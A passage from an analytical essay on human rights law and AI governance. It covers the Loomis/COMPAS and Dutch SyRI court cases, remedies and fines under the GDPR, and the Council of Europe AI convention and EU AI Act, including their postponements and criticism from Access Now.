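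These warnings came too late for Loomis. The trial judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS. That may be true, but it is unsatisfying because people are poor judges of what influenced them, which is partly why researchers study automation bias. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, was troubled that the Supreme Court did not understand the program either. She wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get," yet it had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe explaining the program.

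Even with better disclosure, Loomis could not have proved that the tool was wrong about him, because a man in prison cannot show that he would have stayed out of trouble if the judge had released him. At most he could have shown that the tool was often wrong about people like him, and he did not have the data to do that.

### Why the opponents of SyRI won

SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*, was a Dutch government system for finding fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. It linked records from different agencies in 17 categories, including work, housing and tax. A risk model assigned points for suspicious combinations, and anyone who scored above a cut-off could be named in a "risk report" as worth investigating. The government used SyRI only in what it considered problem districts.

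Civil society groups sued the state, joined by the country's largest trade union federation. The American Society of International Law notes that Philip Alston, the UN's expert on extreme poverty, filed a brief that warned of the threat to the poorest. The claimants relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A state may interfere with that right only if the law provides for the interference and it is necessary in a democratic society for a legitimate purpose.

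In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (February 2020), the Hague District Court accepted that fraud was a serious problem and that the state could link records to fight it. But it found that the legislation did not strike a fair balance, because the use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The state had kept the risk model secret so that people could not change their behaviour to avoid detection. The judges therefore could not check the state's claim that SyRI was a simple decision tree, or whether the system was biased against poor people and immigrants. They held that the provisions governing SyRI had no binding effect.

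The court faulted the government for lacking several safeguards that Ben-Hassine demands. The government had assessed SyRI's effect on data protection once, for the legislation as a whole, and could not justify skipping assessments of individual projects, of which there had been only about five. Analysts checked the results for false alarms, but the court found this insufficient because the method of final selection was secret. Nobody had to tell people that a risk report about them existed, though the state could keep it for two years and pass it to the police on request.

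Both systems were officially only advisory. In Wisconsin, this helped persuade the court to allow the use of COMPAS. The Hague District Court acknowledged that officials could not penalise anyone on the basis of a risk report alone, but held that the report still had a significant effect on a person's private life.

The most important difference between the cases was which side the secrecy hurt. Loomis had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge had relied on an improper factor, and trade secret protection kept evidence from him. In The Hague, the state had to justify its interference with private life, and couldn't because of its own secrecy. The claimants there were also challenging a law rather than a single decision, so they didn't have to find someone SyRI had wrongly accused.

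The facts of each case also affected the outcome. Loomis knew his score and had a long record, and his lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence had it been imposed without COMPAS. The people in SyRI's files knew almost nothing. The two cases therefore do not prove that a European human rights treaty always protects people better than the American constitution. Both still produced results that an ethics code could not have provided. The Dutch claimants stopped a government program, and even Loomis obtained a reasoned public judgment that changed the rules for later defendants.

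SyRI also complicates the argument about vendors. The state itself kept the system's workings secret, so bringing the work back inside government would not have revealed them.

### Remedy and penalties

An effective remedy gives a person a real way to have a decision reviewed and corrected, and to be compensated. Digital Watch records only that Ben-Hassine wanted states to establish "procedures for remedy". She may also have said in Paris that appeal mechanisms are essential because a machine's errors can affect thousands of lives. The captions credit Sana Khareghani with that remark, but they mix up the two women elsewhere.

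The Toronto Declaration is more specific, calling on companies to create clear, independent and visible processes for redress and to make named roles responsible for acting in time. It also says people should be able to appeal and go to court, and that states should provide reparation, which can include compensation, sanctions against those responsible and guarantees that the harm will not recur. By this standard, Loomis received only a review. The SyRI ruling provided something like a guarantee that the harm would not recur.

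Ben-Hassine went further than the Declaration, which mentions sanctions but does not set their size, by tying them to revenue. When she proposed this in 2019, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) had already applied for a year and allowed fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Because such fines grow with revenue, a large company cannot treat them as a minor cost.

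Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, reports that Uber was fined €825 million under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. Uber's revenue in 2024 was about $44 billion, so the fine is about 2% of a year's sales, which is probably what Ben-Hassine meant by a significant impact. But a fine goes to the state, and a driver who lost work because of an automated decision still needs a separate claim to get any money. This is why Ben-Hassine's demand for remedy cannot be treated as part of her demand for penalties.

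### The right to contest AI decisions in 2026

In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR restricts significant decisions made by computer without meaningful human involvement. When such decisions are allowed, people can usually demand human review and contest the result. An organization might try to get around this by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself count as the decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

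Some governments are also addressing the problem that people do not know about the system. Spain's Royal Decree 723/2026 requires employers to tell staff about workplace algorithms, and firms have 30 working days to answer requests from existing workers (Rijo, 2026, *Spain forces employers to tell staff about workplace algorithms*).

The right is less consistently protected elsewhere. At a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026, Zach Lampell of the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law said that people too often have "no meaningful avenue" to challenge AI-driven decisions. Lampell (2026), in *Human Rights and AI Governance*, expects the problem to get worse as AI agents spread, and wants the law to keep a clearly accountable actor in the decision-making process. This adds legal responsibility to Ben-Hassine's idea of a human in the loop.

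Colorado is now writing rules on automated decisions, and the dispute is over what human review must involve. In *Making review rights usable*, a Contestability comment filed in October 2026, Kerry Thornhill argues that people need the specific reasons for decisions about them and a usable way to have those decisions reconsidered. Thornhill also wants records of what the human reviewers considered. A record made at the time would have been better evidence for Loomis's appeal than a judge's later assurance that the score had changed nothing.

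## How human rights rules become binding on AI companies, and where they fall short

The rules Colorado is writing will bind companies because they implement a state law. Human rights usually become binding on companies this way, through a law that a legislature chose to pass.

### From a treaty to a company

A state first ratifies a treaty that contains a right. It then passes a law that sets duties for companies, and a regulator or court enforces that law. Data protection in Europe has gone through all these steps. European states accepted a right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, the EU added a right to data protection in its own charter, and the GDPR turned both into detailed duties. Regulators could then fine Uber, which had never signed a treaty, €825 million.

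A country can also ratify a treaty without making it enforceable in its own courts. The United States ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992 but declared that the covenant's main articles would have no effect in American courts without further legislation. The job applicants suing Workday therefore have to rely on American statutes against discrimination.

Lane (2022), in *Clarifying Human Rights Standards Through Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, examined 99 laws, guidelines and other initiatives that affect AI. She found that international law places no binding human rights obligations on businesses. International bodies rule on whether a state protected people from a company, but they very rarely mention what standard the company should have met. The voluntary UN Guiding Principles are more explicit about companies, but they cover every kind of business,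 so they give AI developers little practical guidance.

A UN committee has urged states to make human rights due diligence a legal duty. The EU did so for some large companies in 2024, though it has since reduced the number covered. A UN working group has been drafting a treaty on business and human rights since 2014, but in 2022 Lane still thought its adoption was fairly distant.

Courts occasionally consider applying international law to companies directly. Su (2022), in *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance*, describes how Eritrean mine workers sued the Canadian company Nevsun, alleging torture. Canada's Supreme Court let the case go ahead in 2020 and refused to rule out that customary international law could bind the company directly. Nevsun settled, so no court has decided whether it does.

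The contrast between binding rights and voluntary ethics therefore holds for companies only where a state has legislated.

### Ben-Hassine on industry and government

In April 2021, Ben-Hassine argued that legislatures had to set rules for technology companies because the industry was unlikely to make the changes she wanted on its own. She was speaking about technology companies in general, and her work at Omidyar Network then focused on encrypted messaging. According to Cheney, she called many large companies' business models "extractive" because they profit from personal data in a way that violates the right to privacy. She wanted companies to transform those models, and she wanted users, researchers and civil society groups, including groups from poorer countries, to have real influence over how companies run their products.

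A company that makes its money from personal data loses revenue if it collects less and its rivals don't. A law removes that disadvantage by applying to all of them. This argument about incentives applies less well to an AI company that sells subscriptions, although such a company can still save money by skipping tests for discrimination.

Her examples of possible rules were controls on advertising, mandatory disclosure of how information spreads, and ways to limit harmful information. The last is awkward because she had campaigned against Egypt's media laws. She also wanted more research on which approaches, "if any", reduce harm.

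In the same remarks she criticised "working groups that get blocked by executives". Yet the World Economic Forum says she served on the Safety-Critical AI Steering Committee of the Partnership on AI, whose standards are voluntary. The partnership's *Our Team* page lists board members from Apple, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, as well as from the American Civil Liberties Union, the Ford Foundation and universities.

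Her service there is consistent with her view if voluntary bodies develop methods that legislators can later use. In Paris in 2018, she had already said that technical standards could complement regulation. The EU's AI Act now gives some standards this role, and they have legal effect only because the legislature provided for it. If a company follows an official European standard, regulators presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

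Omidyar Network's published positions on AI represent the firm, not Ben-Hassine personally. Its *Bending Generative AI's Trajectory Toward a Responsible Tech Future* calls for regulation, legal liability and remedies, as well as agreements on "norms, codes, and compacts". It bases these proposals on benefit to society rather than on human rights treaties. Omidyar Network (2025) responded to the White House's AI Action Plan that July by welcoming some of its proposals and arguing that strong guardrails make innovation and investment possible. The firm has also put together a $30 million portfolio of work on generative AI, according to The Republic. Its program is compatible with Ben-Hassine's position, but someone could support all of it without thinking human rights law should come first.

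### Are human rights too general?

The Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibits discrimination but gives engineers no guidance on training data. When Lane was writing, no human rights treaty mentioned AI and no international court had ruled on it.

In *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill* (2025), Yuval Shany, a former chair of the UN Human Rights Committee, argues that this gap remains. He finds that most international documents on AI either state general principles or set very technical requirements that do not use the language of human rights, with little in between. Some of the largest AI companies have human rights policies, but these are also very general and do not specify how each right applies to their products.

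Shany proposes an international AI bill of human rights with seven principles at this middle level. Rivers's *London Consultations* describes an event where Shany also argued for new rights, including a right to data integrity that would protect people against deepfakes and a right to human interaction when a machine makes a decision. For now he would develop the bill as "soft law", meaning standards that are not legally binding, so it would start out no more enforceable than an ethics code. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights also began that way, and states took 18 years to turn it into treaties.

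The best reply is that general wording lets a right cover technology its drafters never imagined. Su notes that computer scientists have at least 21 definitions of fairness, whereas courts and campaigners have spent decades narrowing what equality and discrimination mean in human rights law. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha says people often turn broad principles into concrete rules as they apply them, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020).

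This is a good defence of human rights as a starting point, but it does not give engineers the numbers they lack. Ben-Hassine can accept that because she wanted states to write more specific rules, though it leaves many of the hardest choices to legislators and standards bodies.

### Weak enforcement and box-ticking

Su's first criticism is that international human rights law can do little beyond stigmatising offenders, although regional systems such as Europe's do better. Where domestic courts are strong, people can sometimes stop a harmful system. A court blocked Arkansas's use of an algorithm that drastically cut care for severely disabled people, leaving some without food or medicine for hours. Uyghurs in Xinjiang have no comparable remedy against the companies whose facial recognition helps the Chinese authorities watch them. The people most exposed to abuse may therefore get the least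 protection from rights that formally apply everywhere.

Su nevertheless concludes that domestic law informed by human rights is better than corporate ethics. A weak state might fail to enforce either, but a treaty gives its citizens and other governments an agreed standard they can insist on. This helps campaigners more than it helps people who need compensation now.

Su's second criticism bears more directly on Ben-Hassine's case because it concerns impact assessments, one of Ben-Hassine's main demands. A company can commission an assessment, satisfy its checklist, and then use the paperwork to defend itself against the people it harmed. Su's example is the assessment of Facebook's role in Myanmar. By her account, it concluded that the company had not caused or contributed to human rights harm there, although UN investigators had found that Facebook played a "determining role" in stirring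 up hatred. Nevsun's external auditor had likewise judged the risk of child labour at its mine to be "remote".

Su thinks relying on such measurements can sometimes make human rights law about as weak as a company's own code. She also objects that an assessment may never cover whether anyone should build the system at all.

These examples are a reason to change who controls the assessment, not to abandon it. A regulator could choose the assessor, people affected could contribute evidence, and a court could examine the result, as the Dutch judges did with the government's safeguards for SyRI. Regulators also need the power to forbid deployment. Without these changes, Ben-Hassine's demand for impact assessments would be easy to meet and would achieve little.

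### Collective harms and the place of ethics

Human rights cases usually begin with an individual, but AI can harm a whole society without doing much to any one person. In a British case that Su cites, Ed Bridges persuaded the Court of Appeal that the police had violated his right to private life by using facial recognition. But a case about one man's privacy could not address the wider business of collecting personal data that makes such surveillance cheap. Similarly, a claim for one person's welfare benefits can leave the design of an automated welfare system unexamined.

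Smuha considers the charge of individualism weak, because free, healthy and educated people also strengthen the society around them. That is true but does not fully address Su's point about business models and unequal power. Su herself provides a better answer with the 2021 finding by Canadian privacy regulators that the company Clearview AI had subjected Canadians to mass surveillance by collecting images of their faces. The finding shows that an authority can use privacy law to judge a whole practice.

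Smuha thinks human rights can give AI governance its direction but can't supply everything a working system needs. Ethics may fill some of the gaps, particularly when a company has to decide whether to do something lawful. Google made such a decision in 2018 when it withdrew from the Pentagon's cloud contract.

Kate Jones, in her 2023 recommendations for Chatham House, a London think tank, advises companies to continue their work on AI ethics, bring human rights experts into their ethics teams, conduct due diligence, and give people a way to seek remedy. She advises governments to consider regulating both public and private uses of AI, and to use their purchasing contracts to make suppliers respect human rights.

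Access Now had also allowed a role for ethics codes, so Jones's proposal is not an objection to its position or to Ben-Hassine's. Lane warns, however, that ethics initiatives may distract from human rights and cause confusion where the two set different standards. The practical answer is to treat the law as a minimum. A company's ethics code may add to its legal duties but does not excuse it from meeting them.

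### The Council of Europe's convention on AI

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, began work on an AI treaty in 2019 and opened it for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI.

The convention was not yet in force by October 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and takes effect about three months after that. The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count towards the three.

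The Council of Europe's text (2024) covers much of what Ben-Hassine had asked for. So does the EU's AI Act, a regulation adopted in June 2024.

| Ben-Hassine's demand | Council of Europe convention | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | States must ensure repeated assessment of risks to human rights | Public bodies and some private users, such as banks assessing credit, must assess high-risk systems before use |
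| Human oversight | Requires oversight suited to the context and risk | Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them |
| Explanation | People must get enough information to contest a decision | People can request an explanation of significant decisions based on many high-risk systems |
| Remedy | "Accessible and effective remedies", where a state's other obligations require them | Complaint to a regulator, but no right to compensation under the Act |
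| Penalties | Sets none | Up to 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices and 3% for most other breaches |

The convention is weaker on companies than on governments. States must apply it to public authorities and to private firms acting for them. For other companies, a state can either apply the convention's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen the first option and Ukraine the second. Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, concluded that this opt-in design makes the treaty "not especially legally binding", as reported in Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights*. This slightly overstates the problem, since a state that chooses other measures must still address the risks. But the state has wide discretion over how to do so, and a person harmed by a company cannot rely on the treaty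 alone.

The convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises this as a "blanket exemption". The convention still requires security activities to comply with international human rights law, so the exemption removes its extra safeguards but leaves older obligations in place. That loss is serious in intelligence work, where people are least likely to learn that a system has singled them out.

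The convention also creates no international court for individuals. Each state must set up independent oversight at home and report to a conference of the states that have joined. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, the Council's own parliamentary assembly called on member states to recognise that the convention applies fully to private companies.

### The EU AI Act

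The AI Act binds companies directly. It bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, lending, policing and border control. It also regulates the makers of general-purpose models, under rules that became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

The EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, the part of the law closest to Ben-Hassine's demands. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An employer using a hiring tool like Amazon's therefore has 16 more months to comply. The European Commission had proposed a delay largely because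 the technical standards were not ready, which shows that relying on standards can delay regulation as well as support it.

The postponement also affects the convention, because the EU declared on ratification that it would apply the treaty to companies by implementing the AI Act. Even if the convention enters into force in 2027, much of what it is supposed to require of European companies may not yet apply. Until it does, people harmed by a high-risk system can still use the GDPR and laws against discrimination. They will have less help obtaining evidence and no new route to compensation, since the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

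### Access Now's criticism and its call for new rules

Access Now had called for enforceable law since 2018, but its 2024 paper, *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance*, described the AI Act and the convention as "so full of exceptions, exemptions, and derogations that they make a mockery" of governing AI by human rights. The paper criticized the Act for failing to ban the most dangerous uses, discriminating against migrants, and exempting police and migration authorities from transparency requirements. Its strongest example against the convention was Israel, which had signed it while using AI to select targets in Gaza.

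The Israeli example shows how little the convention does about military AI, although the laws of war still apply to it. "Mockery" is too harsh a word for the AI Act, which will give job applicants protections that no ethics code provides. The criticism is more persuasive on policing and migration, where the state has the most power over people and the Act lets it disclose less. Shany considered the AI Act too specific to serve as a human rights framework and the convention too general to offer practical guidance.

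Access Now also complained that groups worried about catastrophic AI were diverting attention to "science fiction risks that will never materialize". The case for human rights law does not depend on that prediction. States' duty to protect life extends to foreseeable threats, so someone who expects a catastrophe could support binding rules on the same legal grounds.

At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 7 July 2026, Access Now (2026) called for binding, human rights-centred standards on surveillance technology and AI, and for a halt to AI tools that facilitate violations of human rights or the laws of war. It also urged countries outside the leading AI powers to pool their resources and build their own technical capacity. Access Now had stressed in the Toronto Declaration that existing human rights law already covers machine learning. Its later call for new international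 standards suggests that applying the existing law has not been enough. Access Now did not specify who would enforce the halt, and many of the governments that would have to agree to it have kept their military AI outside the convention.
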